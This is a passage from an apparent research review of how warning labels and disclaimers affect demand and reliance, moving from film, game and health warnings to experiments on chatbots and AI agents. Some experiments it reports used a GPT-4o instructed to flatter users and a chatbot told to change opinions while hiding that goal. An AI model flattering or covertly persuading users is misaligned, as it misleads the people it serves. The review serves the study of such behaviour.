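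One possible reason is that the children didn't notice the symbols, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the younger children's scores fell when the content symbols were there. Another is that the products weren't very appealing. Children in a preliminary test had given them about 2 out of 5, and a label may not do much for an unappealing film. Gosselt and colleagues didn't vary the amount of product information within their experiment, so their explanation for the difference from earlier studies is a plausible guess. An experiment by Nije Bijvank and colleagues (2008) with 310 Dutch children used the same official symbols but put them next to one-paragraph descriptions of games, and it did find a forbidden-fruit effect.

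Decock and Van Looy, at Ghent University, also tested covers but got a different result. They designed six covers for made-up games and made four versions of each, with no label, an 18+ label, a violence label or an invented skull-and-crossbones label. The 41 participants, 20 of them under 18, repeatedly saw two covers side by side and picked the game they would rather buy or play.

The under-18s preferred covers with labels, but the adults had no preference. (The paper's abstract seems to report an effect on adults too, but its results and conclusion clearly report none.) This fits the idea of forbidden fruit, since an 18+ label doesn't forbid anything to an adult. But the violence label sets no age limit, and it attracted the under-18s about as much as the 18+ label did. Decock and Van Looy therefore doubt that reactance explains the whole effect, and think young players may also use labels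 to learn what sort of game they are looking at.

The Ghent result is a weaker challenge to Gosselt and colleagues than it looks. It comes from only 20 people under 18, so it could easily be off by a lot. The method also drew attention to the labels. Each person made 240 choices among the same six pictures, so they saw each picture about 80 times, and after a while the label was the only thing about a cover that changed. Even so, the under-18s picked a labelled cover only about 1.4 more times in every 20 appearances than an unlabelled one, while whether the picture looked menacing or cute made a difference of nearly 9.

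| Study | Participants | What they saw of the product | Label | More wanted with the label? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simmons (1992) | 65 students | A list of titles | A sentence calling one album legally obscene | Yes |
| Christenson (1992) | 145 aged 11–15 | Real album covers | Normal sticker, pointed out in the second study | No |
| Bushman and Stack (1996) | 360 students | A paragraph | Capitals and asterisks | Yes |
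| Bushman (2006) | 900 aged 9–77 | A paragraph | Bold capitals and asterisks | Yes |
| Nije Bijvank and colleagues (2008) | 310 aged 7–17 | A paragraph | Official symbols | Yes |
| Decock and Van Looy | 41 aged 12 and over | Invented covers, shown many times | Official symbols and an invented one | Only by under-18s |
| Gosselt and colleagues | 657 aged 9–11 or 13–15 | Real covers | Official symbols at normal size | No |

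In these studies, how much people knew about the product seems to matter more than how prominent the label was. Christenson pointed the sticker out and still found that it didn't attract people, while Nije Bijvank and colleagues found that ordinary symbols with a short text did. An agent's official page is more like a real DVD cover, because visitors usually see a demonstration and a list of features. An online post that says little more than "even the people who made this call it dangerous" is closer to Simmons's list of albums, and many people may first hear of a tool through such a post.

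### Later reviews and direct measures of reactance

Research on health warnings has involved far more people than the film experiments, and it mostly finds that warnings put people off. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of health warning labels on selection and consumption*, pooled nine randomised studies of food and drink with 12,635 participants. People were 26% less likely to choose a product with a health warning, so if 50 people in 100 would normally pick a sugary drink, about 37 would pick it with a warning. Text-only warnings reduced selection by 21% and those with a picture by 35%, though the difference could be due to chance. All the studies took place online or in laboratories and measured choices straight after people had seen the label once, whereas an agent's user may make the important choices weeks later.

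UNC Lineberger's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* describes a meta-analysis that also found the warnings had their intended effects. The researchers looked for unintended harm, such as people smoking cigarettes instead, and didn't find any.

At least one well-known report of a warning backfiring has failed to replicate. In a 1992 experiment, drinkers who saw an alcohol warning came to believe that alcohol had more benefits. Mackinnon and Lapin (1998), in *Effects of Alcohol Warnings and Advertisements*, failed twice to reproduce this result, the second time with a larger sample. They found that advertisements made people see more benefits and fewer risks in alcohol, which suggests that an AI agent's advertising could influence demand more than its label does.

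Labels can backfire, though. *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines* describes a field study in a hospital, where a health label from a highly credible source increased sales. The increase occurred only in card payments at the emergency department machine, so it may be a fluke or depend on something unusual about the place. The researchers mention reactance as one explanation, and add that people who had waited a long time for treatment may already have been annoyed with the health service.

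Some newer studies measure reactance by asking people about it, which Bushman didn't do. *Impact of health warning labels on snack selection*, an online experiment with more than 4,000 people, found that every label, even plain calorie information, raised reactance compared with no label. Warnings with pictures raised it most. But reactance doesn't always mean that a warning has failed. *Alcohol Health Warning Labels* summarises a Spanish experiment with 128 people in which more severe warnings provoked more reactance than moderate ones and also made people more motivated to drink less. Someone can resent a warning and still follow it, so irritated comments about an agent's safety notice are poor evidence that the notice backfired.

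*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) found that warnings about upsetting material either had no effect on whether people engaged with it or, in some circumstances, increased engagement. The meta-analysis covered only 12 studies and left out general ratings such as PG-13, according to the National Elf Service's *Trigger warnings*, so it didn't test the film labels.

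*Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (Flinders University, 2025) reports a later diary study of 261 people aged 17 to 25, in which nearly 90% of those who saw a trigger warning went on to view the material. Victoria Bridgland, who led the study, describes this as a forbidden-fruit effect. The study had no comparison with similar material without a warning, so it can't establish that effect, and perhaps 90% of people would have looked at that material too. Her explanation doesn't depend on reactance. She argues that a warning as vague as "TW" leaves people curious about what is coming, so they look. "Experimental" is about as vague, and people could install an agent to find out what its maker meant by the label.

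The type of warning also matters. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), a meta-analysis of 66 articles, compared labels that urge people to use less of a product, or to stop using it, with labels that explain how to use it safely. The correlation between the label and people's behaviour was 0.18 for the first type and 0.39 for the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The film and cheese labels were all closer to the first type. A label that tells people to run an agent on a spare computer belongs to the second, so the forbidden-fruit experiments may understate how well it would work.

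### What an experiment on an agent's label would have to measure

We can't estimate from Bushman's cream cheese study how many people would install an agent because its maker calls it experimental. To find out, an experimenter would have to show people a realistic download page, with its usual advertising, and randomly vary the label. One group would need to see no label, since Bushman's results look so different without that comparison. Other groups could see the word "experimental", a fact about what the agent can do, the same fact with advice on safe use, or "use at your own risk". Access should be equally easy for everyone, so that the effect of scarcity isn't confused with the effect of the wording. It would also help to vary who gives the warning, because people may react differently to the maker than to an independent security agency.

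The experimenter would then have to measure several things:

- how much people want the agent
- whether they install it, choose a more restricted version or leave
- which accounts they connect, which computer they use and whether the agent must ask before it acts
- whether they have loosened those settings a few weeks later

To find out why a label worked or backfired, the experimenter would also need to ask people whether they felt pushed around and how dangerous and how capable they thought the agent was, since some may take danger as a sign of capability. Bushman's worry that such questions could reveal the study's purpose is reasonable, but asking them after people have chosen, or asking a separate group, would mostly solve the problem.

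The hardest requirement to meet is sample size. In the invented example of the download page, a label that deterred half of the cautious users reduced risky use from 2.8% to 2.4% of everyone who saw the page. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an experiment would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Bushman's groups had 120 people each. A survey of a few hundred people could measure how much they want an agent, but it would provide almost no evidence about how many end up using it dangerously.

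It isn't clear that anyone has run an experiment like this on an AI agent. The companies that offer agents are in the best position to do it, because they control the download page and can see many of the settings people choose. Google did something similar with Chrome when it tested different connection warnings on randomly chosen users.

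## When a warning is read as a sign of power or honesty

A warning can make people want a product even if they feel no urge to defy it. Someone who reads that an AI agent is dangerous may conclude that it must be very capable. Someone else may conclude that a company willing to admit faults is probably honest about the product's strengths too. Both people are treating the warning as evidence about the product, not showing reactance, so even a politely worded statement of fact could have this effect.

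Experiments, mostly on drugs and advertising, provide some support for both inferences. The few experiments on AI-written text have found small and inconsistent effects, and nobody appears to have tested a danger warning on an AI agent.

### Danger as a sign of strength

People often expect strong medicine to have side effects. Schenk, Fadai and Büchel (2024), in *How side effects can improve treatment efficacy*, tested whether this belief can change how much pain people feel. They told 77 healthy volunteers that they would get a nasal spray containing fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, before the researchers applied painful heat. None of the sprays contained fentanyl. Some caused a mild burning feeling because they contained capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. The rest contained only salt water. The volunteers felt less pain after the spray that burned. The size of the effect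 depended on their beliefs about side effects and on which treatment they thought they were getting.

Researchers who run drug trials worry about this effect. According to a review of cough medicine trials, *Placebo and Side Effects Confound Clinical Trials on New Antitussives*, a dry mouth or nausea can confirm to patients that they are taking the real drug. Their cough may then improve partly because they expect it to.

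The opposite can also happen, as *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment Facilitates the Development of a Belief in Its Effectiveness* reports. Earlier experiments by the same research group suggest that the more often people use a worthless treatment, the more likely they are to think it works. People have little reason to limit their use of a treatment with no side effects. In the same way, people could place unjustified confidence in an agent that never causes visible trouble.

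Schenk's volunteers also felt the side effect, whereas a label only describes a danger. For users of an AI agent, the closest equivalent may be watching it do something startling, like rewriting forty files in a minute, which could impress them far more than the word "dangerous" on a download page.

Users who infer from a danger warning that an AI agent is powerful are partly right. An agent can forward a user's mail to a stranger only if it can read and send mail, so users can tell from a warning about leaked mail some of what the agent can access. They can't tell how well it works. If two agents have the same access, the one that misunderstands instructions more often is more dangerous. The word "experimental" seems less likely than "dangerous" to make users mistake access for skill, since it suggests an unfinished product at least as much as a powerful one.

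### Admitting a fault

Advertising researchers call a message "two-sided" if it gives a product's drawbacks as well as its benefits. Such a message can be more believable than pure praise. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, therefore predicted that a side-effect warning would make an advertisement more trustworthy but the product less appealing. They expected the loss of appeal to outweigh the gain in trust at first, and the gain in trust to outweigh the loss of appeal after a delay.

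Steinhart and colleagues based the prediction on construal-level theory, which holds that people think about the gist of distant events and the details of close ones. They treated a particular side effect as a detail and the advertisement's trustworthiness as part of the gist.

In their first study, 71 smokers in Israel saw an advertisement for an unfamiliar cigarette brand, with or without a warning about the risks of smoking. The researchers then offered them packs at $2 each, telling half that the packs would arrive within 24 hours and the other half that they would arrive in three months. In the second study, 74 women saw an advertisement for an artificial sweetener, again with or without a warning. Half could order it immediately, and the other half got the same offer two weeks later. The participants believed the offers were real, but the researchers never delivered anything.

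| Average number of packs ordered | No warning | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cigarettes, arriving within 24 hours | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Cigarettes, arriving in three months | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Sweetener, offered immediately | 5.50 | 0.33 |
| Sweetener, offered two weeks later | 0.80 | 2.92 |

Two further studies looked at trust in drug advertisements. In one, 76 men saw an advertisement for a hair-loss drug, either with or without a warning. Those who rated it right away trusted the two versions about equally (3.56 with the warning and 3.65 without, on a seven-point scale). Those who rated it two weeks later trusted the version with the warning much more (4.88, against 3.35) and found the drug more attractive when the advertisement included the warning. In the other study, all 34 men saw an advertisement for an erectile-dysfunction drug that included a warning. Those who thought the drug would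 launch the following year trusted the advertisement more and worried less about side effects than those who expected it soon.

The evidence for these large effects is fairly weak. Each group had only about 17 to 20 people, and orders varied so much within groups that a few big ones probably account for much of the 5.16 average. Many of the important comparisons narrowly reached or narrowly missed statistical significance. The four pilot studies, each with 25 people, all narrowly reached it, with t-values between 2.08 and 2.52 when about 2.06 was needed. Samples this small would normally produce more scattered results, so the finding needs a much larger replication before anyone relies on it.

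If the effect is real, most research on warnings would have missed it. The food and drink experiments that Clarke and colleagues pooled, for example, all measured choices right after people saw a label. Marketing experts don't seem to expect the effect. When Steinhart and colleagues showed the cigarette advertisement to 23 marketing professors, the professors thought opinions of the product were more likely to worsen over time than improve.

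In a follow-up, researchers asked 100 women what they remembered of the sweetener advertisement. Judges classed 21% of their recollections as general ("I saw a warning") when the women answered within minutes, and 63% when they answered days later. Someone who reads an article about a risky new agent and installs it a month later may likewise remember that its maker was frank about the dangers but not what the dangers were. A pop-up during installation would remind them of the details, so warnings in news stories and advertisements seem more likely to backfire after a delay than warnings shown at the moment of decision.

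Whether the maker chose to give the warning might also matter, because a voluntary admission is better evidence of honesty than one the law requires. Steinhart and colleagues tried to test this in pilot studies but couldn't, because most participants didn't believe the warning was voluntary. Users may also doubt that "use at your own risk" is voluntary, since it sounds like legal wording.

### Following advice that one distrusts

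An admission can also influence people who don't find it reassuring. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) studied advisers with conflicts of interest. They paired up strangers in Pittsburgh, and in each pair an adviser recommended one of two lotteries to a chooser, who then picked one. Each lottery was a die roll with six possible prizes. Lottery A was clearly better, and 98% of people in an earlier test preferred it. In most pairs, the adviser would win something only if the chooser picked lottery B.

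Some of these advisers had to disclose this in a written statement that ended "so it is in my interest that you choose die B". Choosers who read it trusted the advice less but were far more likely to pick the worse lottery. Later experiments found the same result under different conditions.

| Share of choosers who picked the worse lottery | No disclosure | Adviser disclosed the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
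| First experiment | 42% | 76% |
| Larger prizes | 30% | 75% |
| Adviser knew about a prize that the chooser didn't | 55% | 82% |
| Choice made in front of the adviser | 21% | 71% |
| Choice made after the adviser had left | 12% | 42% |

The choosers rated advisers who disclosed the conflict as no more honest than those who didn't, and in the first experiment they were less pleased with their own choice after a disclosure. They also felt more pressure, because they had in effect heard the disclosure as a request for a favour. They were more likely to say that they wanted to help the adviser and that turning down the recommendation would be uncomfortable.

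The other experiments fit this explanation. When choosers learned of the conflict from the researchers' instructions, 53% picked the worse lottery, compared with 75% when the adviser told them. In another experiment, choosers also knew that the adviser was unaware they had been told, and the share was 43%. Many choosers who gave in while the adviser was watching changed their minds once the adviser had left, which lowered the share from 71% to 41%.

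In a later paper, *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain describe another source of pressure. Rejecting advice after a disclosure can look like accusing the adviser of bias, and people may follow the advice to avoid giving that impression.

Most people install an agent alone, and few would accept a worse product to please Microsoft. The pressure could be much stronger if a colleague recommends an agent and mentions earning a referral bonus, or if a staff member stands beside the visitor at a demonstration like NVIDIA's. Makers could also create some pressure through the label itself, because "research preview" can read as an invitation to help with the research, especially from a small open-source project whose developers the user likes. This last possibility is a guess, since Sah and colleagues studied disclosures of financial interest, not danger.

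When no adviser is present, a disclosure may increase trust. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers trusted a blogger's expertise more, and found the blogger more persuasive, after the blogger disclosed a conflict of interest. The effect was weaker when readers stopped to think about what the disclosure meant. A user who clicks quickly through an agent's set-up screens is unlikely to do that.

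### Disclaimers on AI-written text

The most direct evidence about AI comes from three experiments in *Always Check Important Information!* by Angelica Henestrosa and Joachim Kimmerle. The experiments also form part of Henestrosa's doctoral thesis, *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (2025). Participants read a short text about AI, then a science article that they believed an AI system had written, alone or with a human. They then rated the article, its author or authors, and whether they would read something similar again.

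The third experiment, with 512 German-speaking adults, is the most useful because one group saw no introductory text. The other groups read a basic definition of AI language models, either alone or with the models' strengths, limitations or both. People who read about the limitations rated the author as slightly more credible than the other groups did, as one would expect if they took the admission as a sign of honesty. But people who read only about the strengths also gave the author higher ratings, and those who read about both did not give noticeably different ratings. Any extra detail about an unfamiliar technology may make it seem more trustworthy.

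The limitations text did not significantly affect how credible people found the article or how intelligent they thought the author was. It also did not make them more willing to read such articles.

The second experiment, with 409 Americans, gave a different result. Participants who thought AI alone had written the article rated the author less credible if they had read about AI's limitations (5.51) than if they had read a basic definition (6.32). The first experiment, with 341 people, found no clear difference between describing strengths and describing limitations. Together, the three experiments don't show that admitting limitations reliably helps or hurts an AI system's reputation.

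Many people didn't take in the disclaimers. In the first experiment, Henestrosa had to exclude 284 of 657 participants because they couldn't correctly say how the text had presented AI. The results therefore come only from people who were paying attention, so disclaimers probably matter even less in ordinary use.

Some people take a disclaimer as a good sign. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) mentions one respondent who felt more confident in an AI system because the disclaimer made it seem aware of its own limitations, but gives no figures for how common this reaction is. The survey had only 52 respondents and found no significant effect of where the disclaimer appeared, so it is useful only as an illustration.

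People's stated trust can also be a poor guide to what influences them. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. According to the Royal Society's media release, a text about the unreliability of AI made participants less trusting of AI-generated information in general, but a misleading AI-written article still affected their reasoning just as much. So a warning about an agent may change people's trust in its maker without changing how they use the agent.

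None of these experiments tested whether people see an AI system as more powerful when they are told it is dangerous. The disclaimers described AI as error-prone, which suggests weakness. To test this, researchers would have to tell people that an AI system could do serious damage because of its capabilities.

### Are AI companies' warnings a form of advertising?

AI companies have issued such warnings for years. In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version because of the risk of misuse, then released it that November. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of human extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

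Critics argue that such warnings work as advertising. A company that says its technology could threaten humanity also implies that it is, or soon will be, extraordinarily powerful, and power is what investors and customers pay for. Because the threat is vague and in the future, it gives nobody a reason to avoid today's product. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the related argument that predictions of doom and of utopia are two versions of the same hype.

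The companies reply that their warnings are sincere and that keeping quiet about the risks would be irresponsible. Some evidence suggests they are sincere. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. People with no AI product to sell have given similar warnings, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Warnings can also cost a company money if they lead to regulation or scare off cautious customers.

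Much of this argument is about motives, but a warning's sincerity doesn't determine whether it sells a product. Altman's 2015 essay is decent evidence that he believed what he wrote, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's later warnings attracted customers. Proof that warnings attract customers wouldn't show that anyone issued them for that reason.

A randomised experiment on an agent's label could also settle much of the question about customers. It would need four groups: one that sees no warning, one that sees the company warn of catastrophic misuse, one that sees the same warning from an independent scientist, and one that sees the company admit an ordinary fault. Participants would have to rate both the company's honesty and the agent's abilities, and some would wait several weeks before deciding whether to install the agent.

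If the critics are right, the company's catastrophic warning should make the agent seem more capable and lead more people to install it. If installations and honesty ratings rise but capability ratings do not, people are probably rewarding the company for admitting the risk. If the warning makes the agent seem more capable but fewer people install it, it is bad advertising to users. It might still impress investors, but researchers would have to study them separately.

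Sales figures would be much harder to interpret, because companies tend to give their most serious warnings about their most capable models, which would probably sell well anyway. A jump in subscriptions after a frightening warning therefore wouldn't show that the warning caused it.

Internal documents would be the best evidence of a company's motives for a warning, especially any in which marketing staff discuss how it will affect demand. Comparing how prominently the company publicises different risks would also help. A company that wanted only to look powerful would put possible catastrophes in its headlines and leave embarrassing faults to its help pages. Google's published list of its browser agent's mistakes includes buying things without permission. That admission does little to make the agent look powerful, although it could make Google seem honest.

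Delaying or restricting a product is better evidence of sincerity than words alone, because the company gives up sales. But it isn't conclusive, since limited access can make people want a product more.

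## What disclaimers do to people's reliance on chatbots

ChatGPT's standard notice reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Notices like this are meant to reduce overreliance, which is following an AI system's output when it is wrong. In randomised experiments, general notices have had little or no measurable effect on what people did with a chatbot's answers. Some more specific warnings worked better, and so did showing people the correct answers.

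### A flattering chatbot under four banners

The largest of these experiments concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the responses of 2,610 people who had been through a personal conflict, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable. Each person discussed the conflict over eight turns with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". In earlier research, a chatbot like this made people less willing to repair their conflicts than one that didn't flatter them.

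The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the chat window. One had no banner, and the other three had a banner that stayed on screen throughout the conversation. The mildest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The second warned, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third repeated this warning and added that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

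Afterwards, people rated the chatbot. They also rated how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves.

Ibrahim and colleagues reported the results as effect sizes (d), the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If d is −0.15, the average person who saw the banner scored lower than about 56% of the people who saw none. Before collecting data, the researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect they would treat as meaningful. The table compares each banner with no banner and gives 95% confidence intervals for the last two rows.

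| | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No clear effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | No clear effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
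| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two warnings about flattery made people think slightly less of the chatbot, but neither had a statistically significant effect on how people saw their own conflict.

A study that finds no effect may have missed a real one, especially if the study is small. Its confidence interval, which is narrower in a larger study, shows how big an effect it could have missed. None of the intervals in the last two rows includes a benefit larger than 0.20, so the warnings may have helped people a little but almost certainly didn't help much.

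The study's title goes further and says the labels don't shift the chatbot's influence. Under the researchers' rule, they could conclude that a banner had no meaningful benefit only if its interval excluded a benefit of 0.15. Two of the three banners meet that standard for willingness to repair the conflict. Neither flattery warning meets it for belief in being right, and the mildest banner is borderline. The warnings' estimated effects on belief in being right (−0.08 and −0.09) are nearly as large as their effects on perceived objectivity (−0.11). So the difference between the warnings' effect on what people thought of the chatbot and their effect on how much it influenced them may be smaller than it looks. The experiment measured only whether people thought they should apologise, not whether they did.

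Ibrahim and colleagues suggest why a warning might lower people's opinion of a chatbot without changing their opinion of themselves. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the banners didn't measurably reduce that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters its users in general but doubt that it is flattering them. The banner's wording may have encouraged this doubt, since the researchers told users only that the chatbot "may" agree with them, but had instructed it to take their side.

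Ordinary chatbots don't have such instructions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a default model was measurably sycophantic, but talking to it made people more accurate on questions with a right answer and made their choices more alike on average. A more sycophantic version weakened the second effect. A flattery warning may therefore have less harm to prevent in everyday use than in the banner experiment, except perhaps on subjects such as politics.

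### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's standard notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. The student then saw an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, arguing that the other diagnosis was correct, and could switch. Students who saw the notice switched 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

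This null result is much less informative than the one from the banner experiment. The odds ratio for switching was 1.09, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 2.59. If 15.3% of students switch without a notice, the rate with one could plausibly range from about 8% to 32%. The notice could have halved or doubled the students' reliance on ChatGPT, and a study of this size might not have detected the change.

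The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half as much weight as people gave advice in similar earlier experiments, so the notice had little reliance to reduce. And because the researchers had written each case to fit both diagnoses, a student who switched wasn't clearly making a mistake, so the experiment measured willingness to take advice rather than overreliance.

There was one hint that the notice made students think. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who had not. The difference was just short of statistical significance.

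*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people deal with false or unreliable AI output. It concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the approaches reviewed, but only three of the studies tested a general warning or disclaimer. One was the study of medical students. Another was the experiment by Spearing, Gile and colleagues, in which a text about AI's unreliability lowered trust in AI but didn't protect people from a misleading article. The third, described below, found that a disclaimer helped on one task but not on another.

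Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Someone may doubt an answer but not bother to check it, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, and few measured doubt or checking directly. So when a notice fails, researchers usually can't tell whether people ignored it or took it seriously but had no practical way to check.

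The review found more promise in measures that make checking easier. People relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when it cited its sources, but they relied more on both right and wrong answers when it gave explanations without sources. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

### Warnings that reduced reliance

The clearest success comes from an experiment on political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that was instructed to win them over with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card and a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI. A third also read that "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", along with the position it would argue for and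 its instructions. Participants shown the card could not skip it for the first ten seconds.

Without a disclosure, the chatbot shifted people's attitudes by an average of 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With the AI label, the shift was 13.1 points. A planned test of whether these results were practically the same ruled out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but they didn't learn anything from it, because at least 98% of people in every group, including the one with no label, knew they had been talking to an AI. This probably also explains why the "AI, not human" banner had no effect in the flattery experiment. Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI.

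People who had read the chatbot's instructions, and so knew its goal, still shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as people who saw no disclosure. They argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages, so they hadn't stopped paying attention.

The flattery warnings also described a specific behaviour but had much less effect. One possible reason is that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people what the chatbot would do and in which direction it would push them, so people knew which claims to resist. Someone who reads that a chatbot may agree with them "even when you are wrong" still doesn't know whether they are wrong this time. It may also be easier to argue with a case for a tax policy than with a compliment. In the persuasion experiment, people also had to spend time on the card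 before they could start. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these things mattered. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive, and they warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such disclosures.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a more ordinary disclaimer and got an encouraging result. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The advice was sometimes wrong. For one group, it always ended with a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information". The table covers the logic questions on which people's first answers differed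 from the advice.

| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed correct advice | 66% | 71% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% |

A designer would want this result, because people followed less of the bad advice without rejecting more of the good. When the researchers instead highlighted the uncertain words in GPT-4o's answers, people also followed less of the bad advice (38%), but they seemed to follow less of the good advice too (52%).

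The result is fragile, though. The main measure was the ratio between the two rates in the table. Bo and colleagues tested three treatments on this measure, each once on the logic questions and three times on the jars, using a different definition of reliance each time. Of those 12 comparisons, only the disclaimer's effect on the logic questions was significant, which could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer also didn't make people's final answers significantly more accurate. However, Bo and colleagues cite an earlier classroom study in which a similar reminder made students less reliant on wrong guidance.

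If the effect is real, the conditions may have contributed to it. The reminder came with every answer and included instructions. Participants had already committed to their own answers, which they could compare with the advice, although the medical students had done this too. Participants also earned more for being right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggests that the money could matter. In that experiment, people with access to AI advice largely stopped saying "I don't know" and gave more wrong answers with greater confidence. When they were rewarded for accuracy, they relied on the AI less and overrode it more often.

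### Learning from the right answers

A general disclaimer tells people that an assistant can be wrong, but not when. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people find out when an assistant is wrong. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size.

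Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

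In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one participants had felt unsure about. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer.

| Switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure, shown correct answers | 95% | 61% |
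| Unsure, not shown correct answers | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, shown correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, not shown correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Participants learned to discount a bad assistant only when they saw the correct answers. When they didn't see them, the assistant's record made no significant difference. Participants in the last row had been 95% confident on average, but 48% of them gave up a correct answer after talking to an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row.

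Feedback also made participants more likely to follow the assistant into an error. Of those who had seen it proved right four times, 67% did so, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback.

All the participants had read instructions that included the disclaimer "The advisor may not always be correct" and urged them to think critically. They still relied heavily on the assistant. The experiments can't show whether the disclaimer helped, because there was no group without it.

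The third experiment also included something close to a status label. Some participants got a one-line answer with no reasons, which the instructions called "a hint from an experimental AI assistant". They switched 17% of the time, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The lack of reasons is a more likely cause of the lower rate than the word "experimental", but the two weren't tested separately.

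Jones and colleagues also found that participants' opinions of the assistant did not always match how they used it. In the first experiment, participants who had seen it get four answers wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them followed its advice on the next question. In the second, participants without feedback noticed that the bad assistant made more mistakes than the good one but followed it just as often. They may have felt sure enough to reject a particular claim but not to conclude that the assistant itself was unreliable.

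Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the assistant, but those who enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat better.

These percentages don't show how often chatbots mislead people in everyday life. The assistant had instructions to be as persuasive as possible. In the first three experiments, the participants were psychology students who earned nothing extra for being right. They also had only five short conversations, all in one sitting.

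### From believing an answer to connecting an inbox

Participants in these experiments didn't have to decide whether to give a program access to anything. If someone connects their inbox to an AI agent and later doubts the agent, that won't protect their mail unless they also disconnect the inbox. A label that only makes people more sceptical is therefore even less useful for an agent than for a chatbot.

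But a label might affect what people let a tool access more than what they believe. People don't usually decide to be persuaded, so there is no particular moment when a warning could stop them. Connecting an account is a separate step that a user can refuse, much like continuing to a website after a browser warning. Most people who saw browser warnings about malware and phishing turned back.

In the flattery experiment, both warnings about flattery made people slightly less willing to use the chatbot again. That is the experiment's closest measure to a decision about installing an AI agent, but people were only stating an intention after a single conversation. If the effect carried over to agents, a warning would lead slightly fewer people to install one, and those who did would rely on it about as much as before.

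We can learn less about this from the persuasion experiment. Only 15 of the 1,025 people who reached one of its disclosure cards quit before the chat began, but they were taking part in a study. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that in a real campaign people could ignore the chatbot.

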